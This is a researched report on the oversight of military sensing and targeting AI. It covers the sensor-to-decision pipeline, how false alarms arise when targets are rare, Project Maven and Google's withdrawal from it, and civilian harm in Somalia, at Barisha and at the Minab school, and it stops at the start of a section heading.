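# Oversight of Military Sensing AI: Transparency, Vetted Access, Audits and the Choices of Developers

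## How sensing AI works in military use, and where oversight can act

Sensing AI is software that finds, identifies or tracks people and objects in data from cameras, radar, satellites, microphones or intercepted signals. Armed forces use it to watch coasts and borders, sort through drone video and help choose what to strike. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A program that counts cars for a traffic department can also count trucks outside a barracks, and the company that wrote it may well sell it to both traffic departments and armed forces.

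Armies wanted such software long before it worked. Pierson, who once headed analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that Cold War analysts had more satellite film than they could read, and that the target-recognition programs of the 1980s and 1990s worked poorly when weather, light or terrain changed. Pierson treats 2017 as the turning point, when the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used neural networks to pick out vehicles and equipment in drone video that analysts had no time to watch.

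Whether anyone can prevent or expose misuse of these tools depends largely on what records the tools leave, and on who can read those records or switch the software off. Both vary between the sensor and the final decision.

### From sensor to decision

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a farm building. This is collection, and errors can arise even at this stage. Dust can hide the truck, a net can disguise it, and a wrong clock or coordinate will mislead everyone who uses the video later, even if the picture is sharp. The record should include the original file with its time, position and viewing angle, and a note of the areas the drone did not cover.

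The next step is detection, in which a model trained on many images with the objects of interest marked by people is run on the new video. Each detection is a single output, such as a box around the truck with the label "military vehicle" and a confidence score of 0.8. The user or the developer chooses a threshold, and the display shows only detections that score above it. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the truck is military only if someone has checked the model's scores against known outcomes. The level of detail needed in the label depends on its purpose. An analyst can often make do with "tank", Pierson notes, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and training images for such distinctions go out of date as an adversary modifies its equipment. A reviewer would want the model's version number, the threshold and the score, as well as the detections below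 the threshold, since these can include objects the display never showed the user.

Fusion then combines the detection with data from other sources. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir, which draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Fusion may wrongly link the truck to a passer-by's phone, or to a database entry that was correct three years ago but no longer is. A rumour that arrives through two channels can look like two independent confirmations. To trace such mistakes, an investigator needs the origin and date of every item in the file.

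At the recommendation step, a decision-support system combines detections with other data and proposes actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. It may place the truck third on a list of targets and suggest a weapon. These systems are attractive because they are fast. US forces use the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, to view fused sensor data, manage targets and plan strikes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an Army corps using it demonstrated with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described software agents that would shorten the work further. By then the Pentagon had approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg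 and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). A ranked list can mislead even when everything in it is true, because it steers attention. Wood and colleagues count such framing effects, in which presentation influences choice, among the basic problems of decision support. The record should therefore include the whole list as the user saw it and the options that the software dropped.

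Then a person approves or refuses. This step matters because a false detection from decision-support software does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon can act on it directly (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). But human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to trust an automated output over their own judgement (automation bias) and may have only minutes to decide. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The main US policy on autonomy in weapons offers little help here, because it does not cover software that only analyses, recommends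 or ranks (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*).

A name and a time stamp therefore record little about how an approval was made. Better evidence would cover what the approver had on screen, how long they looked at it, what else they consulted and how often they refuse recommendations. But a low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because an approver who accepts 99 recommendations in 100 may have excellent software or may have stopped reading. An army could find out which by slipping known false targets into exercises.

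The strike then follows, perhaps after a delay in which the targeted truck drives off and a family arrives. The strike log should record the time, the weapon, the aim point and the last observation of the target before the weapon was released.

After a strike, the military assesses whether it hit the right target and who else was hurt. The drone used to find the target may be the only source of information about the result, and its footage does not show people under a collapsed roof. Some armies have staff and procedures for preventing, investigating and answering for harm to civilians, known as civilian harm mitigation. The most valuable record they could keep would link each outcome to the original detection, because without that link nobody can work out how often the software was right in the field.

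Records of this quality are uncommon. Pierson finds that the US has limited doctrine for handling confidence scores, uncertainty and auditability. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers must build in auditability from the design stage.

### False alarms, missed detections and rare targets

A false alarm occurs when the software flags something that is not a target, and a missed detection occurs when it fails to flag a target. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it can be very low when targets are rare.

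Suppose a region has 100,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. The software finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All vehicles | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 vehicles the software flagged as military, 90 were military, a precision of about 8%. It still classified 99% of all vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 99.9%, because only 0.1% of the vehicles were military.

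*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the share of targets among all objects, h the share of targets found and f the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then

precision = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

With p at 0.001, false alarms outnumber correct flags unless f is very small. For half the flags to be right in this example, the software could wrongly flag only 90 of the 99,900 other vehicles, fewer than one in a thousand.

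A precision of 8% is a large gain for an analyst looking for somewhere to start, who now has 1,089 vehicles to check instead of 100,000, with 90 of the 100 targets among them. Pierson's case for making machine-first detection the default rests on savings of this kind. But 8% would be indefensible as grounds for a strike. If a second sensor independently confirms 90% of the correctly flagged military vehicles and 10% of the wrongly flagged ones, 81 true and about 100 false flags remain, and precision rises to 45%. That gain disappears if both sensors make the same mistakes, and the ten military vehicles missed at the start won't be found unless someone searches for them separately.

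Medicine has the same difficulty. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the gullet, using a test set that reflected how rare they are. At settings meant to catch nearly every case, fewer than 4% of each team's flags were correct, even though several teams scored well on the usual ranking measures.

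### Why a good test score may not carry over

Developers often test on data in which targets are common. On 1,000 military and 1,000 other vehicles, the software from the example would produce 900 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. This is higher than in the example only because targets make up a larger share of the vehicles.

Error rates also change with location. A model learns from the roads, vehicles, light and camera angles in its training images, and some of what it learns may not apply elsewhere. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four vehicle detectors on aerial photographs of New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah. The detectors scored between 53% and 63% on average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of flags that are correct,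 across all thresholds. Adapting the detectors with synthetic images of Utah raised the scores to between 69% and 75%, but this required real photographs of Utah and labels for whether each contained a vehicle. An army may have neither for a place it has just begun to watch. Vehicles were also rare in this test, appearing in only 1,510 of the 270,557 Utah test images.

Models that anyone can download do even worse on military footage. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of published detectors on unreleased video of people, cars and armoured vehicles in France and Norway. The best average precision was 29.3%. On small objects filmed from the air, no model reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved most results from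 the air but worsened those from the ground. Some low scores make the models look worse than they are, since a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a miss. But the test put tanks and family cars in a single "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could tell them apart. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data remains crucial.

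Models differ in how much performance they lose when conditions change. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared landmine detectors under familiar and changed conditions, and all of them did worse under the changed ones. The steadiest fell from 0.88 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while most models in the popular YOLO family did well under familiar conditions and then fell much further. A buyer who saw only the results from familiar conditions could not have predicted these drops. The failure may also go unnoticed in use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, giving the example of a model that learned its targets in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

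### Misuse and honest error

Misuse takes three forms. Forbidden use breaks the law or the supplier's terms, as when a unit runs a face-search tool on a whole town although the contract limits it to named suspects. Untested use is use in conditions for which the system was not tested. Unauthorised use is use by people the supplier never meant to have the system, such as an army that obtains a copy through a reseller.

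Untested use is the easiest to overlook because it can happen without bad intent. Assaad and Dorsey describe "intention creep" using the example of Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video but was turned to targeting by operators who experimented with it. Many states must carry out legal reviews of new weapons, but a review of the original function may not cover the later one.

Honest error differs from misuse. An authorised crew may run well-tested software on familiar ground, within the law and the contract, check the result as procedure demands, and still hit a farm truck. The 999 false alarms in the worked example come from software that performs exactly to specification. Better thresholds or better checking would help there, but cutting off the customer would not. If a commander leaves the settings alone after reports of false alarms have piled up, the next error is hard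 to call honest. A false detection also does not excuse a failure to verify the target, for which commanders remain responsible whatever technology they use, as Assaad and Dorsey insist. An outsider who sees only the damage from a strike can seldom tell error from misuse.

### The measures

Vetted access is meant to prevent unauthorised use. In a trusted-partner arrangement, only users vetted by a supplier or government get access, usually with conditions. Under managed access, a data holder releases data case by case to approved users instead of selling them openly. Under export rules, a government requires a licence for certain foreign sales and may also check how the recipient uses the equipment (end-use monitoring). These measures do little about a vetted user who later uses the tool for a forbidden purpose.

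A contract can limit that user by making the supplier's usage policy, which states what customers may do with its product, binding. A contract can instead allow any lawful use, which leaves the supplier no ground of its own for objecting to a use that is legal. In January 2026, the US defence secretary ordered that AI vendors must accept such a term, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

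Technical limits build restrictions into the product. For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun mention limits on target types and on the duration and area of an operation. A developer could similarly make a detector stop working outside the region where it passed its tests. This would prevent use in untested regions as long as the customer could not remove the limit.

Other measures reveal how systems are used. Transparency duties require a supplier or an army to disclose which systems it uses, for what purpose and with what known error rates. In an audit, someone other than the operator checks records or systems against a stated standard. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) want a military system to have independent audits or peer reviews, an off switch and a channel for operators' complaints before it counts as ready.

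After harm occurs, investigators establish the facts, and liability rules determine who is held responsible. A Pentagon official said in a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The statement assigns no responsibility to a developer whose faulty model produced the detection.

### What a developer still controls after delivery

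How much control a developer keeps depends heavily on where the software runs. If the developer hosts the product in its own cloud, it can usually see which accounts use it, when and how much. It can also suspend a customer, disable a function or quickly replace the model. But it may not be able to see what the customer is looking at, because the data is encrypted or the contract forbids inspection. If another company owns the cloud, that company has part of the control.

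Once a model is installed on a classified network, the customer controls the logs and the off switch. The developer learns only what the army chooses to report, or what the developer's own security-cleared staff happen to see and may not repeat outside. Pierson adds that classification routinely keeps developers from getting the data they need to retrain a model, so they may not know that it is failing. Developers can build in limits before delivery, and later withhold updates or decline to renew the contract, but the installed version may keep working for years. Browne and Bailey recommend contract clauses that let the military inspect and update a model without depending on its maker. These clauses make auditing easier, but they also make the developer's threat to withdraw less effective.

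Developers have the least control over models they publish for download. Employees of the arms manufacturers Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt took part in the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, which used only published models. A copy on a computer without an internet connection sends no data to its developer, and no one can recall it. The developer can decide what to publish and on what licence terms, and can sue over a breach if it learns of one.

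### Four questions for every case

Four questions allow a comparison between cases as different as a cloud contract and a shipment of night-vision goggles:

- Who could see the use? This means access to actual records of it, beyond a general knowledge that the customer was an army.
- Who could stop it, whether by a switch, a contract, a licence or an order?
- What set the response in motion: a routine check, an employee, a journalist, or a disaster?
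- What happened afterwards, to the use itself as well as to the supplier and the people harmed?

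## Project Maven's drone-video software: Google's withdrawal and the field record

Before Project Maven, five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The project was meant to automate this work, and Google's withdrawal from it became the best-known case of a supplier abandoning military sensing AI.

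Most of what the public knows about the early years comes from the book *Project Maven* (2026) by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. She interviewed hundreds of people and spoke every Friday for a year with Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project from 2017 to late 2021. Reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) found it even-handed but noted that leaders of military projects generally try to control information, so Manson may at times have received a curated view.

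Before Project Maven began, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. He approved the project in April 2017 and wanted working software in the field by the end of the year.

### What Google was to build

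Cukor wanted Google above all. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor got no response from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and made no progress with the research group Google Brain. He ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers.

Google was to supply software that would find and classify objects in drone video, and a digital map that would show each detection at its coordinates alongside other intelligence. Manson calls the map "a kind of Google Earth for war". An operator could click on a white dot, take the coordinate and target it. The map would have covered most of the path from sensor to decision, although the Pentagon publicly described the project as a way to sift video.

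A Google spokesperson said at the time that the software flagged images for human review, was meant to save lives and was for "non-offensive uses only". Manson disputes this in an interview published as *Project maven military ai katrina manson*. She says that many of the operators did hope to protect US troops and civilians, but that the project's purpose was to select targets. One participant answered "yeah, of course" when she asked whether it had been meant to support strikes.

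### The protest and the 2018 principles

Many Google employees learned of the contract only in 2018, after the work had begun. Thousands signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war. Google decided not to renew the contract. The signers had little evidence of how the military was using the software, and the early versions were too poor to guide many strikes, but Manson's later reporting supports their view of its purpose.

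In June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons or other technologies mainly intended to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with governments and armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

These promises left much open to interpretation. A program that labels trucks in drone video is not a weapon, and whether its main purpose is to injure anyone is debatable. The principles also gave no one outside Google the power to check compliance or to object if the company changed its mind.

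### Who took over the work

After Google decided to withdraw, its algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, Kraus writes. Another company then maintained them for the Maven team until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Apple had played no part in the dispute, but its purchase interrupted the use of the algorithms more abruptly than the protest had.

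The work on the display went to Palantir. When it became clear that Google would not deliver it, Cukor called one of Palantir's early engineers and flew out to make his pitch. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data as well as show it. Over about six months, in competition with other firms, it developed a pilot version of what became the Maven Smart System. Manson's sources told her that the work earned Palantir little at first. But its Pentagon business had been fading, and one source said Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

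Microsoft and Amazon took up other parts of the work. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, US officers in Europe found that Maven's algorithms performed badly with snow and tanks. The officers gathered more satellite images and called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to have the models retrained overnight. By May, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid the word "target". With Maven's help, it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Every US combatant command now has the Maven Smart System, and US forces have used it in the Iran war.

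### Google's return

In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a general-purpose AI platform that runs on Google's Gemini models. By June 2026, the platform had grown from 80,000 to 1.5 million daily users, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). GenAI.mil is mostly a different kind of product from Maven's detectors, but it made Google a major military supplier again.

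Google and the Pentagon reached a classified agreement in April 2026. It lets the military use Gemini in secret work for lawful purposes, but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to a Kyodo report carried in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). The parties have not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exclusions bind the Pentagon or who would decide whether someone had broken them. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

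Google staff objected again, with less effect. Alex Turner, a researcher who opposed the deal from inside, describes the attempt in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Senior managers insisted that the company would not give in. Turner proposed a framework of limits and oversight, but nobody evaluated it, and Google then signed the deal. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. Two more DeepMind researchers had resigned by late October. Google has not withdrawn from the agreement.

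Part of the difference from 2018 is that companies changed how they handle objectors. Manson told Hendrix that many let staff who disliked government work move to another part of the business, which satisfied some of them. The demands have also narrowed. Google's staff wanted no part in war at all in 2018, while Anthropic held out over two particular uses in its 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon.

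### What a refusal can change

Kraus thinks Google's withdrawal had little lasting effect. The company's algorithms still ended up in Afghanistan, other firms "were happy to take its place", and Maven later spread through the whole US military. Replacing Google with Palantir may even have made restraint less likely, because Palantir's leadership enthusiastically backs military work. A supplier that leaves also gives up whatever influence it had over design and testing.

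Others believe that Google's refusal delayed the technology, and some of them regret it. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven's help, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if the project's work on drone video "had not been delayed", and Kraus reports that the writer blamed Google's resistance for the delay. If the writer is right, the protest held the technology back by years.

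The timeline suggests a shorter delay. Google's detection software stayed in use until early 2020, and Palantir's pilot took about half a year. Many military users were reluctant for reasons unrelated to Google, mainly that the early software did not work well. The withdrawal probably delayed the display by some months, and perhaps lost the project some talent that it could not easily replace. It must also have cost money, but the Pentagon classifies Maven's budget, so nobody outside can say how much.

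The protest's clearest effect was to make Maven widely known. Few people outside the Pentagon had heard of it before, and afterwards it was the military's most famous AI project. The publicity may also have led to more secrecy. Not long afterwards, the project became exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for US government records. Kraus reports the timing but does not show that the publicity led to the exemption.

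Google could decline further work on Project Maven, but it could not recall the software it had delivered and had no say over the Pentagon's next supplier. A developer's refusal prevents a use only if the customer cannot get the technology elsewhere, and in 2018 many firms could build object detectors.

### Early accuracy in the field

Maven's first field test was at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. The team chose Somalia partly because one of its members knew a commander there, and partly because a failure would attract little attention. The software arrived in December 2017 and performed badly. It examined each frame separately, so an object it recognised in one frame and missed in the next flickered on the screen. It also marked far too many things. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, it labelled clouds as flying school buses. The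 operators found it useless and disconnected it.

The team then sent a contractor who understood the work of drone analysts to sit with the unit. Together they adjusted details such as how the software marked a person, since a solid blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder while an outlined box left it visible. The operators began to find the tool helpful at times. During one live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

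By the end of 2018 the military was using Maven at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, where it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Manson also reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept.

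The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are the Pentagon's, which Manson published in Bloomberg in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions.

| Software and setting | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Early field use, from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | How many objects the software missed |
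| First-generation models, new terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | How the Pentagon defined accuracy |
| Comparison published in 2024 | Maven about 60%, analysts 84% | False alarms, and time taken |
| Bad conditions, published in 2024 | Maven below 30% | How often such conditions occur |

The under-50% figure in the table's first row measures precision, while the 60% figure is closer to the share of targets found and leaves out false alarms, so the two do not show a rise. The comparison with analysts also leaves out speed. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second.

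All of these figures describe earlier versions of the models, which the military has since retrained many times, and computer vision in general has improved a great deal. Pierson, writing with information current to January 2026, considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. That may well be right, but no newer official accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public, so outsiders cannot confirm that the technology is mature in the conditions in which US forces now use it.

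### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Accuracy on video is only a proxy for who dies, the outcome that matters most. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars, working with The Intercept, tried to examine that outcome directly. Namir Shabibi's analysis appeared in two versions, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

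Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, along with reports of civilian harm from local sources. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results, including the strike and death counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
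| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

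The higher rate is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in four. A few incidents with many victims could also change the death count considerably.

US policy changed during the same period. According to The War Horse, The New York Times reported on 30 March 2017 that President Trump had signed a directive declaring parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to strike. Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. The Intercept lists all of these changes as possible contributors.

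The looser rules applied to only about the last eight months of the "before" period, but to all of the "after" period. Strikes had also begun to rise before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 34 between the directive and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. A fairer comparison would use only strikes under the looser rules, with and without Maven, although the group without it would be small.

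The date the software arrived also doesn't show when it began to matter. The operators at Baledogle soon disconnected it, so some strikes counted as "after Maven" must have happened while nobody was using it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so The Intercept considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

Shabibi's conclusion is more cautious than the headline about rising deaths. The analysis found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. A modest benefit could also have gone unnoticed among so many other changes.

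The death counts are in dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a dataset covering the campaign since 2007, estimates that declared or likely US actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians. US forces had confirmed five. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that US Africa Command had tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The US acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for that year, and the official figures alone would leave almost nothing to compare.

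### The vehicle at Barisha

One strike can be linked to Maven with more confidence. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after work at an olive press. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi writes that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

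Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that helicopters had suddenly fired on them. He lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, seven years later, through Manson's book. Neither Barakat nor the journalists who took up his claim could have known at the time to ask about it.

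As far as the public record shows, the software correctly detected a vehicle. An accuracy test would count this as a success, and so would a comparison with the human observers who had missed it. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the mistake came afterwards, when someone took a vehicle near the raid for a threat. The software contributed by bringing the vehicle to the commander's attention when there was little time to find out who was inside.

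### The case that better detection saves civilians

Supporters of Maven can point to cases where the software could help prevent unintended deaths. The clearest example is the shepherd who walked into view before a strike, since finding him in one second instead of 40 leaves more time to call off the attack. A senior member of the project who watched US forces fire on their own side in 2011 argued to Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot", because it could have recognised patterns that people had missed. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

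People who work on civilian protection accept part of this case. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the nonprofit Center for Civilians in Conflict says that AI could help armies improve their record on civilian casualties, provided that people remain accountable.

The benefit of detection software depends on what it looks for and what kind of mistake the crew is about to make. A detector that marks every person near a target can prevent a strike when the crew has overlooked someone. It helps much less when the crew has seen everyone but misjudged who they are. The Kabul strike involved such a misjudgement, because the crew had followed an aid worker's car believing he was a militant. Better detection might still have shown them more of the people around the car, but that does not support the claim that Maven would have saved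 all ten victims.

A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that software can do so by spotting civilians and warning signs quickly, but considers the overall effect unclear because more efficient targeting may also lead to more strikes. If software halved the risk to civilians in each strike but the number of strikes tripled, civilian deaths would rise by half. Stories like that of the shepherd show only that Maven has led crews to call off attacks. To show that it protects civilians, the Pentagon would need to publish how often that happened and how often Maven led crews to attack.

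### What outsiders can check

The exemption from freedom-of-information requests prevents researchers from using the usual method to get Maven's test results by terrain, its false-alarm rates or a list of the strikes it supported. For other military AI work, this method is slow but available. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's dealings with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and obtained enough to publish *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Researchers studying Maven must rely on comparisons of the kind Airwars made and interviews with insiders, who choose what to tell. Members of Congress with access to classified information can ask for more, but they can seldom publish the answers.

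Suppliers cannot fill the gap, because classified networks also limit what they can see, as Manson found with Maven. Even if Google had stayed, its engineers might never have learned of a strike like the one at Barisha.

Ending the exemption would help only if the records exist. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets of a recent night of strikes. According to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, this was believed to be the first such public statement about individual US strikes. Airwars later asked whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed the student, Abdul-Rahman. Central Command first answered that there was no indication of it, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes its officer had described.

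Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. Some of Manson's sources told her that modern systems tag every piece of data, so investigators who looked could trace a decision back to its origins. But the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments that Airwars has read did not examine the technology behind the choice of target.

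Basic figures on US strikes in Somalia have become harder to get. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It reported at least 104 strikes there between January and the end of November 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

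## The Minab school strike and the checks inside the US military

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were choosing targets that day with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built after Google left Project Maven. Nobody outside the military could have stopped the strike, so any safeguard had to come from the military's own databases, reviewers and commanders.

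### What the Maven Smart System does

The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, drew on 179 data sources, and the number has since grown. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, lists radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications among the sources. Staff used to consult eight or nine separate systems and move detections between them by hand, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley.

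Some targets are first detected in drone or satellite images. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around an object, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. On one screen, a user can then select the object as a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Other targets come from existing military records. Commanders can ask for a list of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The site in Minab very probably came from existing records, since it was a fixed site and had been in US databases for years.

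Under US doctrine, a military commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. Military lawyers review the standing target lists. Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional.

Since late 2024 the platform has also included language models. So far the model has been Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has now barred in a dispute over contract terms. Analysts can use such a model to ask questions in plain language, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Accounts differ on whether Claude picks targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested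 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more limited role, scanning and summarising documents.

The speed of the campaign is better documented. CSIS credits the platform with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days.

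### The strike and the number of dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the Guards still used the base next to it. When news of the war arrived that morning, staff began calling parents to collect their children. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the first missile. Witnesses said the first missile hit at about 11:16 or 11:20. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that staff then moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, and that the second missile hit that area too. Few of those sheltering there survived.

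The published death tolls range from 156 to more than 175.

| Who gives the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, March 2026 | 168 | Most |
| Iranian officials quoted by Reuters, July 2026 | More than 175 | Not given separately |

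The lower figures are better supported. Airwars (2026) identified all 157 people by name, and none of the children was older than 13. The prosecutor's count explicitly replaced the earlier Iranian figure of 168, which still circulates.

### How a school stayed on the target list

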